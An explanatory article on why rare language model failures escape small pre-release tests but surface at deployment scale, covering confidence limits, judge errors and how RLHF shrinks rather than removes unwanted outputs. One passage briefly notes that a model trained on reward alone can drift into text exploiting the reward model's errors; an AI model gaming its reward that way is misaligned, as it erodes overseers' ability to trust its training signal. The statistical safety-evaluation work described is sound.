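# Rare language model behaviors that small evaluations miss and deployment brings out

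## What are rare model behaviors, and why does scale bring them out?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same question can get different responses. A rare behavior is a kind of response that appears only once in thousands, millions or even more queries. It may be harmful, such as a dangerous medical claim, or unusually good, such as a proof that the model normally fails to find. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before release, and users then send it millions or billions. A behavior with odds of one in a million will probably never appear in testing, but some user will almost certainly encounter it.

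### How a model produces a response

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) say a typical token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. They describe a language model as a function that maps a string of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. To write a response, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the response.

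The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set out:

p(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A model's output distribution assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt under given sampling settings. Its tail consists of the responses with very low probability.

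If every token in a 200-token response had a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact wording would be 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. Nearly every long response is very improbable in this sense, even an ordinary one. A rare behavior therefore has to be a property that many different responses share, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those responses. Dorman and colleagues define the property using an "observable", a function that turns a response into a number. In one of their examples, the observable is a readability score, and they ask how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

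The sampling settings matter because the model's raw output for each token is a score, called a logit, and the software still has to turn the scores into probabilities. With z_i as the logit of token i, the usual formula is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

or, more briefly, p_i is proportional to exp(z_i / T). T is the temperature. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits 5, 3 and 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At T = 0.5 the third token falls to 0.03%, and at T = 2 it rises to 9%. A temperature below 1 thus moves probability toward the tokens that were already likely, and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution.

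As the temperature T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. In principle, greedy decoding gives one fixed response per prompt, so a behavior that appears in 1% of samples at T = 1 would appear either every time or never. This is one reason the choice of temperature changes what an evaluation can find. Greedy decoding may not produce the most likely response overall, because a slightly less likely first token can lead to much more likely tokens later.

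### Flat and sharpened distributions

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For responses with probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, it is

H = −Σ p_i log2(p_i)

in bits. It is zero if one response is certain, and for five responses it reaches its maximum, 2.32 bits, when all five are equally likely. A sharpened distribution is an output distribution with low entropy, in which a few responses hold nearly all the probability.

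The table shows two invented distributions over the same five responses to a user who asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take in a day.

| Response | Flat | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| States the correct limit | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| States the correct limit and suggests asking a pharmacist | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Asks for the user's age and weight first | 0.20 | 0.009 |
| Declines to answer | 0.15 | 0.0009 |
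| States a dangerously high limit | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Entropy | 2.23 bits | 0.33 bits |

A tester who samples 1,000 responses from the flat distribution will see the dangerous answer about 100 times. With the sharpened distribution, the same tester has a 90% chance of never seeing it. But if a million users ask the question, about 100 of them will get the dangerous answer.

A low-entropy distribution can still be unsafe. If we swap the first and last numbers in the sharpened column, the entropy is still 0.33 bits, but the model gives dangerous advice 95% of the time. Rare failures occur when the distribution is sharpened and an unwanted response is far down in its tail.

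Alignment training tends to produce that combination. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which contains many different ways to continue almost any passage. They then post-train it to give responses that people or grading programs rate as good, and add safety constraints against harmful ones. Post-training moves probability toward a narrower set of approved responses. Dorman and colleagues write that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models, and that post-training and guardrails push these outputs toward the tails of the distribution. They offer this as background and do not measure it, so their paper is weak evidence for how far the probabilities fall. It still gives reason to study the problem, provided that training leaves some probability in the tail.

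### Elicitation probability, failure rate and judge

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on a prompt's "elicitation probability", the probability that one sampled response to the prompt shows a given behavior. This is a finer measure than whether a single response shows the behavior. In the table, the elicitation probability of a dangerous answer is 0.1 for the flat distribution and 0.0001 for the sharpened one. This probability can be estimated directly by sampling many responses to the same prompt and counting how many show the behavior. Jones and colleagues found that many of their prompts had elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%, and that even a prompt the model usually refuses can sometimes get a useful answer.

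A judge is the program, model or person that decides whether a response shows the behavior. Judges range from careful human readers to crude text searches. For one measure, Jones and colleagues counted a response as useful to a wrongdoer if a particular keyword appeared anywhere in it. Every measured probability depends on the judge, and for rare behaviors the judge's mistakes can far outnumber the real cases. If a behavior occurs once in a million responses and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, the tester gets about a thousand false alarms for each real case.

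The failure rate is the elicitation probability of an unwanted behavior, averaged over a stated distribution of prompts. The distribution must be stated because a model can fail far more often on prompts that people wrote to cause trouble than in ordinary conversations. The average also doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million fails every time, or that every prompt fails once in a million samples.

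### The arithmetic of scale

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of queries. Each query passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number of failures is np. When p is small, 1 − e^(−np) is a very good approximation to the first formula, so nearly everything depends on the product np. Here are the values for p = 10^-6, one failure in a million:

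| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If a model fails on one query in a million, a test of 1,000 samples has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, while deploying the same model for 10 million queries should produce about ten. Jones and colleagues separate this effect from the more familiar worry that test prompts differ from what users send. Such a mismatch makes the problem worse, but even a perfectly representative test of 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss the failure.

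Real prompts differ in their elicitation probabilities, p_1 up to p_n. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, often still works. If the prompts are drawn independently from the distribution over which the failure rate is defined, using that rate as p gives the right probability before the specific prompts are known.

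Independence is the shakier assumption. Users copy prompts from one another, and a prompt that reliably produces a failure may reach the model a thousand times in an afternoon. The expected number of failures is still np, since expectations add whether or not the events are independent, but the failures come in clumps. At a rate of one in a million, clumps of a thousand would arrive about once per billion queries, so even a fairly large test could easily contain no failures.

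In practice, n can be in the billions. Anthropic's summary of the Jones paper, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, contrasts thousands of test examples with billions of queries a day. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.627 billion messages a day from ChatGPT users in late June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. Their count covers only consumer plans, not business or education accounts.

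In July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Volume has probably grown since. OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If that figure also refers to weekly users, and they still send 26 messages each a week, the total would be about 3.7 billion messages a day. The rate of 26 may be too low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Other companies' software adds further traffic through OpenAI's programming interfaces, which OpenAI has said process more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or 21.6 trillion a day.

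Even at the 2025 volume of 2.6 billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means roughly 2,600 failures a day, or one every 33 seconds. A small test will probably miss a failure if its rate is below about 1 over the number of test samples, and a large deployment will probably reveal it if its rate is above about 1 over the number of queries. With 1,000 test samples and one day of queries, the range between these two rates covers more than six orders of magnitude.

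### Agents take many steps per task

So far one query has meant one response. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses the next action. A single task may take hundreds of these steps, and each one is another chance for something to go wrong.

If each step has a probability q of an unwanted action, a task of s steps contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^s. If q is one in a million and a task has 300 steps, this probability is about 0.03%, roughly 300 times that of a single step. A test of 100 such tasks would have about a 3% chance of catching the failure. OpenAI has reported over 2 million weekly users for Codex, its coding agent. If 2 million users each ran one 300-step task a week, the agent would take 600 million steps a week, and we would expect about 600 unwanted actions.

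Steps differ in risk, which this calculation ignores. An agent can delete the wrong database only at a step where it has access to a database, so most steps may carry no risk. Steps also depend on each other, because the agent reads its own earlier work. A misunderstanding at step 20 is still in the text at step 21 and may make a bad action there much more likely. The exact formula replaces q at each step with the probability of a failure at that step given that none has happened yet. Testers can rarely measure those probabilities one by one, so it usually makes more sense to estimate a failure rate for the whole task.

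### When one failure is enough

For many harms, the number that matters is np, the expected number of failures. More than 40 million people a day bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. If each asked one question and one answer in a million were dangerous, there would be about 40 dangerous answers a day. That is serious, but the total harm is proportional to the number of failures, so halving the failure rate halves the harm. A developer can also reasonably compare the remaining errors with those people would have gotten from a search engine or a hurried consultation.

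Other harms come almost entirely from the first failure. If a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a second copy of those instructions adds little. Jones and colleagues write of such cases that "even a single failure can be catastrophic". The relevant measure for these harms is the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^n, and halving the failure rate may barely reduce it. Suppose a developer expects ten failures in 10 million queries and then halves the failure rate. The chance of at least one failure falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%. To bring it down to 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in a billion, a thousand times lower than the original.

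The right p for that calculation depends on whether we are estimating harmful responses or actual catastrophes. A judge who flags a response as harmful has not established that the instructions work, or that the person who received them was able and willing to use them. The probability of a catastrophe per query is the elicitation probability multiplied by the probabilities of those further conditions, so it may be far smaller. Repeated sampling can estimate the elicitation probability, but it provides very little information about the people who receive the responses.

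## What does a test with no failures show?

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit falls as the number of samples grows. If a model fails at rate p on the prompts it will face in deployment, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent samples from those prompts is (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 samples and a failure rate of 1%, that probability is 0.004%, so a test with no failures is strong evidence against a rate of 1%. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the probability is 37%, so the same result doesn't rule that rate out.

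The usual cut-off is 5%. The 95% upper limit, p_U, is the rate at which a clean test would have had exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − p_U)^n = 0.05, so p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p_U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p_U is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 1,000 samples contain no failures, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.299%, and the rule of three gives 0.3%. A model that fails at that rate would produce about 3,000 failures in a million queries, and nearly 8 million a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume.

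The 95% means that if twenty models all had a failure rate of 0.3%, about one of them would pass a 1,000-sample test without a failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.3%, and 0.3% is not an estimate of the rate. Drug regulators use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Their guidance also applies it to side effects that are discovered only after a drug is on sale, which can make a very rare effect look more common than it is.

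Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact limit for small clinical trials and warn against concluding from a few clean results that a treatment is harmless. They also turn the formula around to plan a trial. To show that a rate is below p_0, with an error probability of α, the trial needs

n = ln α / ln(1 − p_0)

clean results. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients take the drug with an added protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, we can say with 90% confidence that the rate under that treatment is below 31%.

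By the same formula, a developer who wants to show at 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million samples needs about 3 million samples with no failures. To have a good chance of passing that test, the model has to fail much less often than once in a million. A model that fails once in 2 million samples has a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails once in 10 million has a 74% chance.

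All of this assumes independent samples, and ten responses to each of 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent samples.

### When a few failures turn up

The textbook interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of samples. It works badly for rare events. With two failures in 1,000 samples, it runs from −0.08% to 0.48%, and with no failures it shrinks to zero alone. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that its actual coverage (the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate) is erratic, and that the textbook advice on when it is safe to use is unreliable.

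The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly. After x failures in n samples, its upper end is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which x or more would. Two failures in 1,000 samples give an interval from 0.024% to 0.72%, a thirtyfold range. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about 3.7/n. This is higher than the rule of three's 3/n because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three allows 5% on one side.

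Exact 95% intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they have to be longer than approximate intervals to guarantee this. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) calculates how much longer they are and how many extra samples a tester needs to bring them down to a given length. This caution usually makes sense for a safety claim.

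### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the failure rate lies below some value, which is usually what people want to know. It needs a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that describes what we believed before the test. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density at failure rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). After x failures in n samples, the updated distribution is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), so a and b act as counts of imaginary failures and passes added to the real ones.

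The Beta(1, 1) prior makes all failure rates equally likely. The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), and its main advantage is that it gives consistent answers whether we work with the failure rate or a transformation of it, such as its logarithm. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Jeffreys interval or the Wilson interval, another approximate method. With two failures in 1,000, the Jeffreys interval runs from 0.042% to 0.64%, not far from the exact interval.

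The choice of prior matters much more when a test finds no failures. The table gives the 95th percentile of the updated distribution for the failure rate after 1,000 samples with no failures.

| Prior | No failures | Ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.30% | 1.69% |
| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | 0.19% | 1.63% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.058% | 1.58% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.0003% | 1.57% |

The four priors give nearly the same limit after ten failures, but after none the highest limit is almost a thousand times the lowest. All four have at some point been considered "noninformative". The result in the last row is absurd because Beta(0.01, 0.01) puts nearly all its probability close to 0 and close to 1, so a single sample without a failure is enough to give an 87% probability that the failure rate is below one in a million. Kerman uses a similar one-sample example to argue that such priors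 are far too informative, and adds that a prior's influence is easiest to see when the count is zero.

We could instead use a prior that contains real information. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue for this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, partly because different noninformative priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. If the previous version of a model failed 20 times in 100,000 samples, we could use Beta(20, 99,980) as the prior for the new version. Then 1,000 samples without a failure give an upper limit of 0.028%, about a tenth of what the rule of three gives. But nearly all the evidence for that limit comes from the old model. The limit is reliable only if the new version behaves like its predecessor, and further training may well have changed its behavior.

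### How many samples does it take to measure a rate?

An upper limit is cheaper than a measurement. The standard error of an observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is about 1/√(np). Setting this equal to e and solving for n gives

n ≈ 1/(p e²)

For a relative standard error of e, the expected number of failures, np, must be 1/e². An error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are, and an error of 50% takes four. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

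| True rate p | Clean samples for a 95% limit of p | Samples for 50% relative error | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 300 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 10 million |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 4 million | 100 million |

If generating and judging a response costs one cent, the test in the last cell costs $1 million for one behavior in one model. Measuring each prompt separately multiplies that cost. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, more than 3 million responses per model. A request with an elicitation probability of 10^-4 would still have a 37% chance of showing no failures. They drew these samples mainly to check a method that needs far fewer.

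### Is the new model safer than the old one?

Developers often want to know whether a change in training made failures rarer, and this takes more samples still, because both rates are uncertain. Let the old model fail at rate p and the new one at rate rp, with r below 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (1 + r) / (p (1 − r)²)

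samples from each model. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%.

| Improvement | Samples per model | If the old rate is 10^-3 | If the old rate is 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer failures | 353/p | 353,000 | 35 million |
| Half as many | 47/p | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| A tenth as many | 11/p | 11,000 | 1.1 million |

The last row is rough, since it expects only about one failure from the new model.

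A developer who already knows the old failure rate p precisely, perhaps from deployment records, needs only 3/p samples from the new model. A model that still failed at the old rate would have only a 5% chance of showing no failures in that many samples. This test works well for large improvements. A new model that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance of showing no failures, but one that fails half as often has only a 22% chance.

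Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give a real case in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write code that compares two secret tokens in constant time. The model fails when it writes a plain equality check, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples each from the original and fine-tuned models typically contain no failures, so both failure rates get the same upper limit of 0.15%, and the test can't show whether fine-tuning helped. With a few hundred thousand samples in total, the 95% intervals no longer overlapped, and the fine-tuned model failed less often.

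### Errors by the judge

Their judge was a parser that recognizes one kind of expression, so it makes few mistakes. Most behaviors need a less exact judge, often another language model. Such a judge makes more mistakes, so counting the failures it finds is not enough.

A judge's sensitivity, q_1, is the probability that it flags a real failure. Its specificity, q_0, is the probability that it passes a harmless response. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge flags a share

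f = q_1 θ + (1 − q_0)(1 − θ)

of all responses. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, which would be very good for a language model. With a true rate of one in a million, 10 million responses would produce about 1,000 false alarms and nine real catches. The number of false alarms alone varies by about 32 from one run to the next, so the nine real catches vanish in the noise. A model with no failures at all would give practically the same count.

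Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that epidemiologists know as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from 1978:

θ = (f + q_0 − 1) / (q_0 + q_1 − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way for language-model judges. Testers estimate q_0 and q_1 from a calibration set, a batch of responses that both people and the judge have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the error in the raw count has a predictable direction. In terms of failures, the count is too high when the true rate is below (1 − q_0)/(2 − q_0 − q_1) and too low when it is above. For the judge in the example, the crossover is at 0.1%, and below that rate false alarms outnumber the failures the judge misses.

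The correction fails when q_0 + q_1 is 1, because the denominator is then zero and the judge flags harmless and harmful responses equally often. Close to that point, the estimate becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. For a judge good enough to measure rare failures, q_0 + q_1 is far from 1, and the difficulty is in the numerator, where we subtract one small number from another that is almost equal to it.

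Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate. When failures are rare, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate matters most. It adds about (1 − q_0)/m_0 to the variance, where 1 − q_0 is the false-alarm rate and m_0 is the number of harmless responses in the calibration set. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 and 10,000 labeled harmless responses, the resulting standard error is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the one-in-a-million rate we want to measure. Reducing the standard error to one in a million, still as large as the rate itself, would take 100 million human labels.

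The corrected rate is negative when the judge flags a smaller share of responses than its estimated false-alarm rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier decides whether pairs of review comments are similar. It wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the corrected estimate is positive only when the classifier matches more than 3.2% of pairs, and the study sets negative estimates to zero. The exact interval for that false-alarm rate runs from 0.7% to 9%.

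An option that takes less work is to have people read everything the judge flags. In the example, they would read about 1,000 responses out of 10 million and find the nine real failures. Dividing nine by the judge's sensitivity then gives an estimate of ten failures in total. This deals with false alarms, but the tester still needs to know what share of failures the judge misses.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated gate meant to catch bad conversations flagged none of 100, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in the same conversations. With no flags, the correction gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true failure rate. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the software around the judge. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge wrote notes about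 suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks, so the notes had no effect. This is one company's agent, and other systems may do much better. But a test with zero flags should be trusted only after checking that the whole pipeline can produce a flag.

If the judge has sensitivity q_1, meaning it catches that fraction of failures, and it flags nothing in n samples, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes about 3/(n q_1). In an earlier batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%. If a judge caught the same share of individual failures, the limit after 1,000 samples with no flags would rise from 0.3% to 1.4%. If it caught none, the test would set no upper limit.

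A random batch of responses contains almost no rare failures on which to measure the judge's sensitivity, so testers have to collect or provoke some for the calibration set. The correction still works if the judge detects these failures as reliably as the ones that arise in ordinary use. But provoked failures may be more blatant, in which case the tester will overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

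### How many responses until the first unsafe one?

The limits so far each apply to a whole distribution of prompts. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) try to set a separate limit for each prompt. They define T as the number of responses a tester has to draw from a prompt to get the first unsafe one, and look for a number L that T will reach or exceed with, say, 90% probability.

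Let T be the position of the first unsafe response. If responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the chance that T is at least L is (1 − p)^(L−1). For p = 0.001, the average T is 1,000, but the 90% lower bound on T is only 106, because the first unsafe response can come early.

Many prompts will produce no unsafe response before the tester's budget runs out. Dropping these prompts makes the model look worse than it is, and treating them as safe forever makes it look better. Davidov and colleagues instead use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. A prompt with 500 safe responses is recorded as a censored observation, which means we know only that T, the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one, is more than 500.

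The method first trains a regression model to predict the bound from the text of the prompt. These predictions can be wrong, so the method corrects them using a separate set of calibration prompts. Suppose the predicted bound for one of these prompts is 300. If the tester draws 300 clean responses, the prompt counts in favor of the prediction, even though its T remains unknown. If the 120th response is unsafe, the prompt counts against the prediction. If the tester stopped after 100 clean responses, the prompt doesn't show whether the prediction holds, so the method gives extra weight to similar prompts that did get enough samples. The method then adjusts all the predictions together, choosing the highest bounds that keep the weighted share of early failures at or below 10%.

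For the weights to be right, the tester must fix each prompt's sampling limit before seeing its responses. The most efficient design in the paper either samples a prompt to its predicted bound, up to a cap, or skips it. A sampled prompt that had a 25% chance of selection counts four times, and the design sets these chances to keep the weights as small as the budget allows.

The guarantee holds for any language model, however poorly the regression model predicts, though poor predictions make the bounds less useful. It also allows responses to the same prompt to depend on one another. However, new prompts must come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and the guaranteed coverage is lower than the 90% target. According to the paper's informal statement of the theorem, 20,000 calibration prompts with no extra weighting guarantee about 87% coverage, with 95% confidence. If the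 largest possible weight is 10, the guarantee falls to about 72%. Actual coverage can be much closer to the target.

Davidov and colleagues used about 99,000 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for testing toxic output, and generated some 30 million completions with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. The uncorrected predictions were too cautious. A simple calibration that ignored the prompt when setting sampling limits gave invalid and erratic bounds at small budgets. The optimized version stayed close to 90% at every budget, and its bounds rose as the budget grew. The researchers used an automatic toxicity classifier to label completions as unsafe and treated its labels as correct, so its errors affect all of these results.

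The 90% is also an average over prompts. A developer who selects the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume that nine in ten of those bounds will hold, since the selection may favor prompts whose bounds are too high. The bounds in this experiment were all below 2,400 responses. If responses are independent, a 90% bound of 2,400 corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 1 in 23,000. A prompt that fails once in a million samples would have a bound of about 105,000.

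## Does alignment training remove unwanted behaviors or make them rarer?

Alignment training mostly makes unwanted behaviors rarer. In the standard mathematical model of this training, the probability of an unwanted response falls by a finite factor, so it never reaches zero. That factor can be large enough that the behavior no longer matters in practice, but it often isn't in the small open models that researchers have sampled heavily.

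Developers usually do this training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes responses, a scoring program gives each response y a reward r(y), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scoring program is typically a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. If training pursues the reward alone, the model may drift into strange or repetitive text that exploits the reward model's errors. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reward training. With π for the new output distribution and π_ref for the reference model's, the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

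KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as π moves probability to responses that were unlikely under π_ref. Training then tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of drifting.

### The best possible result of reward training

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the distribution that maximizes this expression. A Lagrange multiplier λ keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

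r(y) − β (ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), with Z as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, we get

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In physics, this is called the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that it also has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence, so no finite reward can reduce a nonzero prior probability to zero.

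For two responses a and b, Z cancels out:

π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

So if an unwanted response scores lower than a good one by some finite amount, training divides its odds by a finite number. Suppose the reference model shows an unwanted behavior in 2% of its responses, and each of these scores 10β below all the others. Its share after training is

0.02 × e^(−10) / (0.98 + 0.02 × e^(−10)) ≈ 9.3 × 10^-7

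or about one in a million. The table gives the result for other gaps, and the number of failures if every query at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.6 billion a day carried this risk.

| Reward gap | Share after training | Failures at 2.6 billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 52 million a day |
| 5β | 1.4 × 10^-4 | 360,000 a day |
| 10β | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 2,400 a day |
| 20β | 4.2 × 10^-11 | one every nine days |
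| 30β | 1.9 × 10^-15 | one every 550 years |

Every further 2.3β makes the behavior ten times rarer. At 30β, the difference between rare and gone has no practical importance.

Gaps that large may be common. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained one small model with a β of 0.2 and another with a β of 2, and described both penalties as relatively high. The probability of a response that scores ten points too low would fall by a factor of 5 × 10^21 with the first penalty and only about 150 with the second. If β is small, any response with a clearly lower reward keeps almost none of its probability. As β goes to zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring responses that the reference model could produce (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

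Failures can still survive in two ways. First, the reward model can make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly scores one in a hundred of the unwanted responses in our example as highly as a good response. These responses keep their share of about 0.02%, roughly 220 times the share left to all the other unwanted responses combined, so the reward model's mistakes may account for nearly all the remaining failures. Second, training may never reach the optimum.

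### Where real training departs from the formula

Without a KL penalty, the optimum would put all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, but training stops before reaching it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this case under idealized learning dynamics, where the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with time. In the simplest version, the distribution after training time t is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)), which is the earlier formula with t in place of 1/β. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a KL penalty, and the probability of an unwanted response again falls by a finite factor.

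Real training probably reduces rare failures more slowly than this. It usually uses responses written by the current model, so it directly lowers the probability of a bad response only if the model produces that response during training, as Zhao and colleagues explain. If each training step draws 1,000 responses and a behavior occurs once in a million, the behavior appears about once every 1,000 steps. As training makes the behavior rarer, there are fewer examples of it to train on.

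Suppose a model has two possible responses, one good and one bad, each with its own logit, and training follows the plain gradient of the expected reward. Once the bad response's probability p is small, it falls at a rate proportional to p², so 1/p grows linearly with training time. Reducing p from 2% to one in a million then takes about 1,000 times as long as reducing it from 2% to 0.1%, compared with only about three times as long under the idealized dynamics.

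Zhao and colleagues saw the slowdown in a toy experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, to complete the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward and no KL penalty. With so few possible completions, they could calculate the exact probability that a completion would contain a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning cut this probability quickly at first but then made little further progress. Their own method trains a second model to produce low-scoring responses, so the main model keeps getting examples of them to learn from. It reduced the probability much further, but the average reward was almost the same for all methods, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the difference.

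The method also gave a better trade-off between average performance and rare failures on two larger models, of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters. Both are still small, and the advantage depended on training being close to finished. Training takes longer to converge with weaker KL penalties, and in those runs the standard methods made better use of the computation that this method devoted to extra sampling.

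Some developers avoid reinforcement learning and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Training then no longer depends on what the current model happens to write. However, Zhao and colleagues note that the model may not learn to avoid bad responses that are missing or rare in the data set.

The formula also treats each response to each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. This can make failures either rarer or more common than the formula predicts. Lowering the probability of one insult may also lower that of many similar insults that never came up in training. But training may have little effect on responses to prompts unlike any in the training set. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) cites research showing that aligned models rely mainly on the first few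 tokens of a response to refuse, so refusals may be especially uneven.

A network may also be unable to represent the optimal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case, when β is small, training tends toward putting nearly all the probability on a few acceptable responses, because a network can learn that easily. This would make failures rarer than the formula implies, but the prediction is qualitative and doesn't include an estimate of how much rarer.

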